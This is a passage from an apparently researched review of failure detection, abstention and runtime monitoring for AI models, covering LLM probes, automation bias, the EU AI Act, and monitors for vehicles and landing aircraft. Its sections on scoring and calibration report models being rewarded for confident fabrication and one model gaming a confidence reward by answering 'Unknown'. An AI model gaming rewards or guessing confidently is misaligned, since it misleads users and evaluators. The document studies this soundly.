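Reasoning may have a similar effect. Althoubi measured how often two independently sampled wrong answers to the same problem matched, and found that turning reasoning on raised the rate in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on graduate-level science questions, it rose from 61% to 74%. Reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which the models were mostly wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out in majority voting. The remaining errors are still harder to detect by checking whether answers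 agree.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a small test in which Claude Opus 4.7 answered each of 48 science questions ten times. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the most common answer was correct on only 58% of the 48. The most common answer was therefore wrong on at least a third of the high-agreement questions.

### Probes and second models

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal states to predict whether the model's answer is right. It learns from examples of right and wrong answers, much as ConfidNet does for image classifiers. Because it does not rely on answers varying between samples, it can detect some errors that the model repeats.

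*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) compares probes with entropy on four small models. On trivia questions, the probe had the higher AUROC for Qwen3 4B (88.8% against 84.4%), while semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (88.4% against 81.3%). Combining the two kinds of score usually worked better than using either alone. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, entropy scores could not bring selective risk below 15% without rejecting nearly all answers, and adding the probe lowered this minimum. On the hardest medical questions, however, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its target error rates.

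Researchers disagree about how well probes work elsewhere. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 99.7% on one benchmark and 90% to 93% on a harder one. Scores as high as those on the first benchmark suggest that its true and false answers differ in some easily detected way, perhaps in style. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports 69.3% for a detector calibrated on only 50 general examples, and cites earlier evidence that probes transfer between similar tasks but fail on very different ones. The score of Tan and colleagues' probe on repeated science errors fell from 79% to 73% when they trained it on trivia instead. To use a probe, a hospital would probably need answers from its own task, marked as right or wrong, and access to the model's internal states, which companies selling closed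 models generally do not provide.

A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's internal states. The last row of the table shows the result. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) needs no marked answers because it measures how improbable the first model's answer is under the second. Either method can miss a falsehood that both models learned from the same sources.

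### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

Wrong answers would do less harm if models said "I don't know" more often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that both training and testing discourage this. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood stated with confidence.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Grammar follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not, so a model can only memorize them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with error-free text, a model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof applies to models whose probabilities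 are calibrated to the training text, so later training can lower the rate below this limit by teaching the model to abstain.

Most benchmarks then work against abstaining, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose instead that an error costs L points. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

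p > L / (1 + L).

This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of c = 1/(1 + L). A penalty of L = 9 points gives c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the apparent value of a simple safeguard. Four models each answered 4,326 factual questions twice, and the system abstained when a model judged its own two answers inconsistent. The error rates below are derived from the reported scores.

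| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds, but a leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would show only a seven-point loss. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that existing benchmarks state the penalty for errors in each question. When they did this, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, and the safeguard improved the score at every penalty. But without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty evidently does not stop a model from being overconfident.

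The experiment shows that scoring can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but it does not show that changing the scoring would make models more cautious, since nobody retrained a model. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a change to a benchmark directly affects training only if developers also train on that benchmark. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the original analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but does not separate them experimentally. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their judgments also rewards fabrication.

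Rewarding a model for accurate confidence can also discourage it from guessing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small model that, when trained with such a reward, learned to answer some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0 instead of making an educated guess. The stated confidence was accurate because "Unknown" was never the right answer.

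### Abstaining and its cost

Current models often fail to abstain on questions they cannot answer correctly. *ROUNDS* (2026) asked models for diagnoses and allowed them to decline. GPT-5-mini declined 5.3% of cases and was wrong on about 22%. Anthropic's Sonnet declined none and was wrong on 16%. When the prompt included the opinions of five clinicians, split three to two, GPT-5-mini declined 15.4%, so whether it answered depended partly on the clinicians' opinions.

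More capable language models are not reliably better at abstaining when they should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at abstaining and that training for reasoning made abstention worse, even as it improved accuracy. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an explicit option to abstain to medical multiple-choice questions helped much more than using a larger model or more advanced prompting.

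Unnecessary abstentions are easiest to measure when testers know which questions have answers. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested 13 models on 614 questions about 104 reports. Physicians had written the questions without seeing the reports, so 154 of the questions had no answer in the reports. The models had to quote the answer or say that there was none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave false answers to 11.7% of the unanswerable questions and Llama 4 Maverick to 22.7%, although their overall scores were almost the same. The share of answerable questions for which a model said that there was no answer ranged from 5.7% for Claude Opus 5 to 20.2% for Ministral 3 14B.

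Sinha and McDonald then added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt, and 12 of the 13 models abstained more often. Together the models gave 55 fewer false answers, but they also withheld 272 answers they had previously given to answerable questions. About three-quarters of those answers had been at least half right, as measured by word overlap. If a false answer is as bad as ten refusals, 272 refusals are as bad as about 27 false answers, so the change was worthwhile overall. But one model accounted for most of the reduction in false answers, so the change may not have been worthwhile for many of the others.

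If a developer reports only accuracy on answered questions, readers can't see these drawbacks. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing systems at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 could skip questions about conflicting personal records. It answered 92.3% of them with 70.3% accuracy, compared with 68.6% when it had to answer everything.

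Sinha and McDonald had more success with a vote. They kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models also considered the question answerable, and they chose the required number using a separate half of the reports. This lowered the false-answer rate by four percentage points on average, with no detectable change in the overall score. The vote cannot restore an answer that a model has wrongly withheld, and it requires running all 13 models on every question.

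## Whether detection is a precondition for deployment

Every method described so far misses some errors and rejects some correct answers. A hospital or regulator could still refuse to allow any model that lacks a detector. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. The model will make errors that testing cannot rule out.
2. Some of those errors can cause grave harm.
3. When a detector flags an error, a safe fallback can prevent the harm in time.
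4. No other safeguard does this well enough.

If all four premises are true, nobody should deploy the model without a detector. How well each premise holds depends on the task. The argument also leaves out what happens if nobody uses the model.

### Residual errors and the alternative to the model

Some errors will almost certainly remain after testing. By the rule of three, showing that silent failures are very rare can take millions of cases. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) calls perfect accuracy an unrealistic goal and recommends designing the surrounding system to cope with errors. But testing also cannot rule out that a detector will miss some errors.

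The harm an error does depends on how the model's output is used. If a hospital uses a model only to set the order in which radiologists read X-rays, a wrong "no abnormality" delays a diagnosis. If the hospital sends the patient home because of that answer, the delay may be fatal.

The risk of grave harm is not enough to make detection a precondition for deployment, because current practice also causes harm. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 80 serious findings a year, and a model without a detector would miss 50. Banning the model would mean 30 more missed findings a year. If a detector could reduce the 50 to 20, the hospital should add it, but until a suitable one exists, the model alone is better than the radiologists alone.

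But the figure of 50 comes from tests on past X-rays, and a new scanner might raise it to 120. Without detection, the hospital might not notice that the model had become worse than the radiologists. It would at least need to have radiologists regularly check a sample of the model's answers, or use a monitor such as D3M that looks for deterioration across many cases.

### Fallbacks and other safeguards

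Khokhar and colleagues give the example of a car that reads a road sign with low confidence. It can check the sign against GPS data or prompt the driver to take over. Both fallbacks take time, and at 30 meters per second, the car travels 15 meters during a half-second delay. In a 2025 review from the University of York, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli found that very few papers on OOD detection report how long their methods take to run, and even fewer consider the worst-case run time.

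A detector adds little in tasks that have no safe fallback. A car can stop on a quiet street, but stopping in a fast lane may cause a crash, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. The lack of a fallback does not justify using the model without a detector. The model would have to be reliable enough by itself, which is much harder to show.

Other safeguards can sometimes replace a detector. A radar can trigger the brakes when something is in the way, however the camera's classifier labels it. A second radiologist can read every X-ray without seeing the model's answer. These safeguards could also be considered failure detection, since they reveal when the model is wrong, so the fourth premise depends on what counts as detection. For dangerous tasks, it is easy to defend a rule that requires some way of noticing errors, but much harder to defend one that requires a confidence score or an OOD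 detector.

Any safeguard may fail on the same inputs as the model. Khokhar and colleagues measure this risk for a group of classifiers by the share of cases that all of them get wrong. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model from separate algorithms wrapped around it. Built-in detectors save computation but depend heavily on the model's quality. Even a separate algorithm is only partly independent if it uses the model's features.

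A detector can have high overall recall and still miss many of the model's errors on one disease. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 10 of them on tuberculosis, and the detector catches 95. It may have caught all 90 of the other errors but only half of the tuberculosis errors. If tuberculosis became more common, the detector's overall recall would fall.

### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

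Suppose a model makes 100,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong. A detector catches 95% of the failures and falsely flags 5% of the correct predictions. It raises 95 true alarms and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false ones, so 95 of its 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are real. A hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would get about 14 alarms a day, of which roughly one every four days would be real.

If w is the share of predictions that are wrong, r the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

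precision = r w / (r w + f (1 − w)).

If the model were wrong 5% of the time, half of the same detector's alarms would be real. Improving the model therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, even if the detector is just as good. When only one prediction in 1,000 is wrong, at least half of the alarms will be real only if the detector falsely flags no more than about 0.1% of correct predictions.

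The detector reduces silent failures from 100 to 5, but it raises many false alarms. Chow's rule gives the condition under which it reduces the total loss. If a silent failure has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the total loss is 100 without the detector and 5 + 5,090c with it. The two are equal when c = 95 / 5,090, or about 0.019, which is the detector's precision. The detector is therefore worthwhile only if a silent failure is at least 54 times as bad as a rejection. Missing a collapsed lung is probably that much worse than using a few minutes of a radiologist's time, but a silent failure in a car may not be that much worse than a rejection that makes the car brake hard in traffic.

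### The people who answer the alarms

This calculation assumes that whoever receives an alarm always corrects the error. According to the human-factors research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people sometimes stop using an aid, often because of its false alarms. They may also rely on it too much (automation bias), following its wrong advice or overlooking problems it did not flag. A radiologist who has found 53 of the last 54 alarms to be false has little reason to study the next one closely. One who trusts the detector may look less carefully at unflagged X-rays, including the five silent failures.

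A human check is a poor substitute for a detector if the human sees the model's answer first, because automation bias can be strong even among experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, of which 12 out of 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

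The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while annotating data. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they had a favorable view of AI.

A detector could prevent some of this by hiding predictions that are probably wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, and a patient may have any combination of them. Each clinician decided on treatments for three patients without AI and six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that were probably wrong.

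The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so their simulated detector was far better than a real one would be. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct. For the conditions on which the model was likely to be wrong, clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Seeing the predictions reduced this to 50%. Hiding them brought the rate partway back to 62%, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice.

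Before their six cases with AI, clinicians in the hidden-prediction group had to confirm that the model might or might not have predicted the condition. Some may still have found the message reassuring. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients, missing a treatment may be worse than giving an unnecessary one. A developer therefore cannot assume that clinicians will treat rejected cases as well as they would have without the model.

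*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI when they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. However, making every decision this way takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save. Explanations are a less dependable way to reduce over-reliance and can even increase it, though they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task unaided.

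### Unequal effects of rejection

Rejecting uncertain predictions can benefit some groups of people much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which a misleading cue often accompanies the right answer. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who are most likely to be undiagnosed.

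Suppose the model's predictions are correct for 60 of 100 such patients. Its confidence is low for 30 of the correct predictions and 10 of the wrong ones, and high for the rest. Rejecting the low-confidence predictions leaves 30 correct and 30 wrong, so accuracy for this group falls from 60% to 50%. Accuracy over all patients could still rise if most of the wrong predictions for other patients had low confidence.

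Jones and colleagues found that, on a dataset of celebrity photographs, the model's accuracy on the worst-off group fell as it rejected more images. On a language task, rejecting half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Later work found similar results. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that letting an income-prediction model abstain when uncertain improved its overall performance, but its false-negative rates differed by as much as 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) also found that abstaining reduced the error rate without making outcomes more balanced between groups.

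Jones and colleagues had more success when they first trained a model to be about equally accurate for every group. Rejecting uncertain cases then improved accuracy for every group. However, this training requires group labels for the training examples, which hospitals may not have.

Another option is to show uncertain predictions with a warning instead of hiding them. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare the two options under UK law, using credit decisions and predictions of reoffending as examples. If a model is uncertain more often about one group, hiding its uncertain predictions sends more of that group to slower and less consistent human review. They argue that both options risk unlawful discrimination, but that a warning is easier to justify under the Equality Act 2010. They are less sure that warnings lead to better decisions. There is reason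 for doubt in medicine, since wrong predictions misled clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, although those predictions carried no warning.

### Detection as part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Hodge and colleagues explain how OOD detection can contribute to a safety case. Engineers define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work, and determine how each component could contribute to an accident. They use this analysis to set requirements for the component, and independent testers check that it meets them before deployment. During use, monitors check whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold.

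The review uses traffic signs to illustrate three problems. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it. A simple check of the car's location would prevent only the first problem. An OOD detector might flag the rare sign, but the sign that the model failed to learn may closely resemble the training data, so catching that error would require failure detection.

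Hodge and colleagues argue that a good OOD detector is not enough to ensure safety. They criticize papers that treat "out-of-distribution" as another word for "unsafe", since a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones. They also note that a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%. Monitors also need to check the sensors, the flow of data, and the model's speed and outputs.

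The review is more favorable to the claim that detection is necessary, describing OOD detection as a vital part of keeping autonomous systems safe. This is convincing for a robot or car that will encounter situations its designers did not anticipate and must often respond without human help. It is less convincing for a diagnostic model if a radiologist reads every X-ray independently.

A safety case can also show which part of a system most needs improvement. Let w be the model's error rate, m the share of errors that the detector misses, and h the share of flagged errors that cause harm anyway because the fallback fails. The rate of harmful errors is then

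w × [m + (1 − m) × h].

Suppose a model gets 0.1% of its predictions wrong, the detector misses 5% of those errors, and the fallback fails to correct 20% of the errors the detector catches. Then 100,000 predictions lead to 24 harmful errors. A perfect detector would reduce this to 20, and a perfect fallback would reduce it to 5. If radiologists dismiss a fifth of the true alarms, the hospital should work on reducing those dismissals before buying a better detector.

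Hodge and colleagues recommend setting numerical requirements for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given recall, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They consider a low miss rate more important than a high AUROC but warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies across many industries. Its strictest technical requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include certain products covered by EU safety law, AI safety components of those products, and systems for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, education and border management (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026.

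| Article | What it requires | Relevance to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Acceptable remaining risk, and tests against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance | A provider may need a detector to make the risk acceptable |
| 13, information for users | Instructions that give the system's accuracy and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it | Users learn where errors are likely, but not which predictions are wrong |
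| 14, human oversight | People able to monitor the system, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely | The closest of the four to a duty to detect failures |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Appropriate accuracy, and as much resilience to errors and faults as possible | Backup and fail-safe plans are optional, but something must trigger them |

None of these articles mentions confidence scores or out-of-distribution detection. Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that trained staff and a clear display are enough. That argument is weak for silent failures, because a clinician who sees "no abnormality, 94%" has no sign that the system has failed.

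The EU AI Act comes closest to describing a runtime monitor in recital 75, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The recital suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside set limits. But it offers these mechanisms as an example, and recitals explain a law without creating duties.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act does not specify clearly enough what robustness means or how to test it, so providers have little guidance on how to show that they comply. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail.

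Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this will achieve much. The duty falls on the provider, but automation bias also depends on working conditions, which the organization using the system controls. That organization must assign competent overseers, but the Act does not make it responsible for keeping them aware of the bias. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

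These requirements do not apply directly to every dangerous product. Diagnostic AI counts as high-risk, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes, but cars and aircraft are in Section B of the Act's Annex I, to which Articles 9 to 15 do not directly apply. Lawmakers instead have to take the requirements into account when they write rules for those industries. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, moved machinery into the same section. It also allows the European Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to other products, such as medical devices, if the safety laws for those products already give equal protection.

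The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A failure detector can fit this definition, so a detector that itself uses AI may have to meet the high-risk requirements too.

As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements do not yet apply. The amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for products and their safety components. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

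Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers later units of the same model, so a company that starts selling a diagnostic system without a detector in July 2028 could keep selling it after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

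## Guidelines and evidence in driving and aviation

The rules on detection for cars and aircraft come mainly from vehicle and aviation regulators, because Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to these products. Those rules start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a system is designed for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, on approving driverless vehicles, lists weather, geography, time of day and road features among the possible limits of an ODD.

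### Fog, an unusual vehicle and a missed pedestrian

Suppose an automated shuttle has an operational design domain (ODD) of city streets, in daylight and clear weather, at up to 50 km/h. If it meets dense fog, it is outside its ODD and should not be driving, even if its training data include thousands of foggy images and its detector finds every pedestrian in them.

On another day, a horse-drawn carriage turns into the street. City streets contain all sorts of traffic, so the carriage is within the ODD. But if no training image shows one, it is out-of-distribution (OOD). The shuttle may still respond correctly, for example by keeping its distance as it would from any large vehicle.

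Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in an ordinary coat who is crossing the street at noon. She is within the operational design domain (ODD) and looks like thousands of people in the training images. The image is outside only the model scope, which is the set of inputs on which the model is correct.

As with the traffic signs that Hodge and colleagues describe, each case needs a different check: a visibility sensor or weather report for the fog, an OOD detector for the carriage, and failure detection for the pedestrian.

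Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked a public set of 12,212 training images for a landing system against the operational design domain (ODD) they had specified, and only 64% were inside it. An ODD written for a whole vehicle also contains little detail about individual images. For example, "clear weather" does not specify how much haze an image may contain before the monitor should reject it.

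### From a rejected prediction to a stopped car

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) and its camera takes 30 images a second. The detector and its monitor need 50 milliseconds per image. The monitor flags a prediction, but a single alarm is probably false, so the system waits for two more flagged images before it reacts. By then about 0.12 seconds have passed and the car has traveled 2.3 meters.

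The system then has to choose a fallback.

| Fallback | Time | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with radar for half a second | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Slow to half speed, braking at 2 m/s² | 5 s | 75 m |
| Stop, braking at 4 m/s² | 5 s | 50 m |
| Give the driver ten seconds to take over | 10 s | 200 m |

If the detector has missed a pedestrian 40 meters ahead, the car would still hit her at about 36 km/h when braking at 4 m/s². Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in time, but braking this hard at every false alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

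The European Commission's regulation separates driving functions that work in milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, from those that take seconds, such as choosing a lane. A monitor that needs half a second per image could support a decision to leave a foggy highway but would be of little use for emergency braking.

The fallback can also go wrong if it depends on the same faulty perception. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. But its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this response.

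### Why a missed object is hard to detect

A classifier gives every image a label, so it always produces a confidence score to check. An object detector instead outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and discards boxes whose scores are too low. If it misses a pedestrian, the list has no box for her and no score. An empty street and a street with one undetected pedestrian can both produce an empty list. If the detector also finds three cars with 98% confidence, those scores don't show whether it missed a pedestrian.

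Sometimes the detector produces a box for the missed person but discards it because its score is low. A monitor could treat these low-scoring boxes as warnings, but shadows, posters and reflections also produce them. In other cases the detector produces no box for the person, so this monitor would miss them too.

Testers need a convention for deciding whether a detection is correct. They usually compare the predicted box with the true one using intersection over union (IoU), the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 pixels wide and 10 high, and the predicted one is 2 pixels too far to the right, they overlap by 80 square pixels and cover 120 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. This detection counts as correct if the required IoU is 0.5, a common choice, but as a failure if it is 0.7.

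Comparing successive images can reveal missed objects. If the detector finds a pedestrian in ten images but not in the eleventh, it has probably missed her. This doesn't work if the detector has missed her from the start. In that case, another sensor may find her, or a monitor can examine the whole image for signs that the detector is likely to miss someone.

### Predicting which images contain missed people

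Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor of this last kind for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. They labeled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it, and safe otherwise. The monitor learned from these labels to predict whether a new image is safe.

The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features for an image with those from DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabeled images. Trained layers convert each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, and the monitor measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. DINO is included because its features may reflect a half-hidden person or an odd pose that YOLOv8's features do not.

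Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs and kept it for unfamiliar kinds of images. They then measured what share of the people YOLOv8 found in the images that the monitor accepted. The table compares their monitor with an OOD score based on the distance to the nearest training examples.

| Test images | No monitor | Nearest-neighbor distance | Zimmermann and colleagues |
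|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 32.8% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds of images | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the OOD score was almost useless for separating safe from unsafe images, with an AUROC of 54.3% compared with 92.9% for the new monitor. As in the example of the pedestrian at noon, the images with missed people were not unusual, so measuring how unusual they were did not help. The OOD score did better on sketches, where unfamiliarity was the main problem.

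The comparison favors the new monitor because it learned from labeled examples of missed people and the OOD score did not. A monitor that learned from the same labels but used only DINO's features reached 69.1% on ordinary photographs. Another version, which used both sets of features but an ordinary classifier instead of the angle, reached 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining the two sets of features, and little from the angle.

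The paper's conclusion reports results of about 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the measured average for unfamiliar images is much weaker, at 34.2%. In fog, rain and snow, the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in accepted images.

It missed 15.5% of them even on ordinary photographs. The paper also does not report what share of all images the monitor rejected. That share matters because a car cannot stop for every crowd, and the monitor may reject many crowded scenes, since they contain the most people to miss.

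Running DINO alongside YOLOv8 takes considerable extra computation, and Zimmermann and colleagues left measuring the delay to later work. They suggest checking only some of the images in a video. If a car moving at 20 meters per second checked every tenth image from a camera that records 30 images per second, it would travel almost 7 meters between checks.

### Three kinds of monitor for a landing aircraft

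Dario and colleagues compared monitors for all three boundaries on the same task, finding the runway in an image taken during landing. Their ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with standard markings, and an aircraft in a normal landing position between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away. They trained a small version of the YOLO detector on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways, all within the ODD. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways, some of them outside the ODD.

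They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or reported one that was not there, with a required IoU of 0.7. The three monitors worked as follows:

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, which a real aircraft would get from other sensors, against the normal range for landing.
- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, color saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). It rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
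- The failure detector resembled Outside-the-Box. It checked whether the features of each detected runway fell within the ranges typical of correct detections.

Dario and colleagues report errors and rejections as shares of all images. Their "residual hazard" is the generalized risk, the share of all images for which a wrong prediction is accepted. The last column of the table gives the selective risk, the error rate among accepted images, which is calculated from their results.

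| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Failure detector | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and failure detector | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images and hardly reduced the error rate among the rest. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have lowered the share of images accepted despite an error from 20.2% to about 12.0%, close to the monitors' 10.5%.

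The model was wrong on about 38% of the images that the failure detector rejected, compared with 22% of those the ODD monitor rejected, 21% of those the OOD monitor rejected, and 20% of all images. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two did not lower the selective risk.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the three together caught nearly as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone. This is weak evidence, because two monitors that each rejected a random 20% of images would together catch 36% of the errors, close to the 40% sum of their individual rates.

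An ODD monitor can be worthwhile even if it predicts errors poorly. It keeps the system within the conditions engineers tested. They can also verify the monitor much more easily than a neural network, because it applies simple rules to measured quantities.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images with five effects, including fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not detect the corruptions because it used only the aircraft's position and angle, which they did not change. It therefore missed fog, even though the written ODD excluded it. The table shows the results for four of the 15 corruptions.

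| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | OOD monitor: wrong and accepted | OOD monitor: right but rejected | Failure detector: wrong and accepted | Failure detector: right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

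The OOD monitor caught nearly every error in heavy fog, but only by rejecting about 95% of the images, most of which the detector had handled correctly. By Chow's rule, rejecting every image in heavy fog would be reasonable if a silent failure were more than about 3.4 times as bad as a rejection. A silent failure could plausibly be that much worse during a landing, if the pilots have other instruments or can land elsewhere.

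The OOD monitor rejected every image under heavy noise and under four other corruptions, so catching every error in those cases shows only that it recognized the corruption. It missed most errors under medium frosted blur, presumably because this blur hardly changes the four properties the monitor measures.

The failure detector missed most errors in all four cases. Dario and colleagues explain that corruption disturbs the features it relies on. Another reason may be that it checks the features of detected runways, so it may have nothing to check when the runway detector finds none.

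They recommend using an OOD monitor to remove clearly abnormal images and a failure detector to judge the rest. But they conclude that these monitors reject too many usable images to be used in safety-critical systems. They tested only simple monitors, and better ones exist, so the experiment does not show that the approach must fail.

### The UN rules on automated driving

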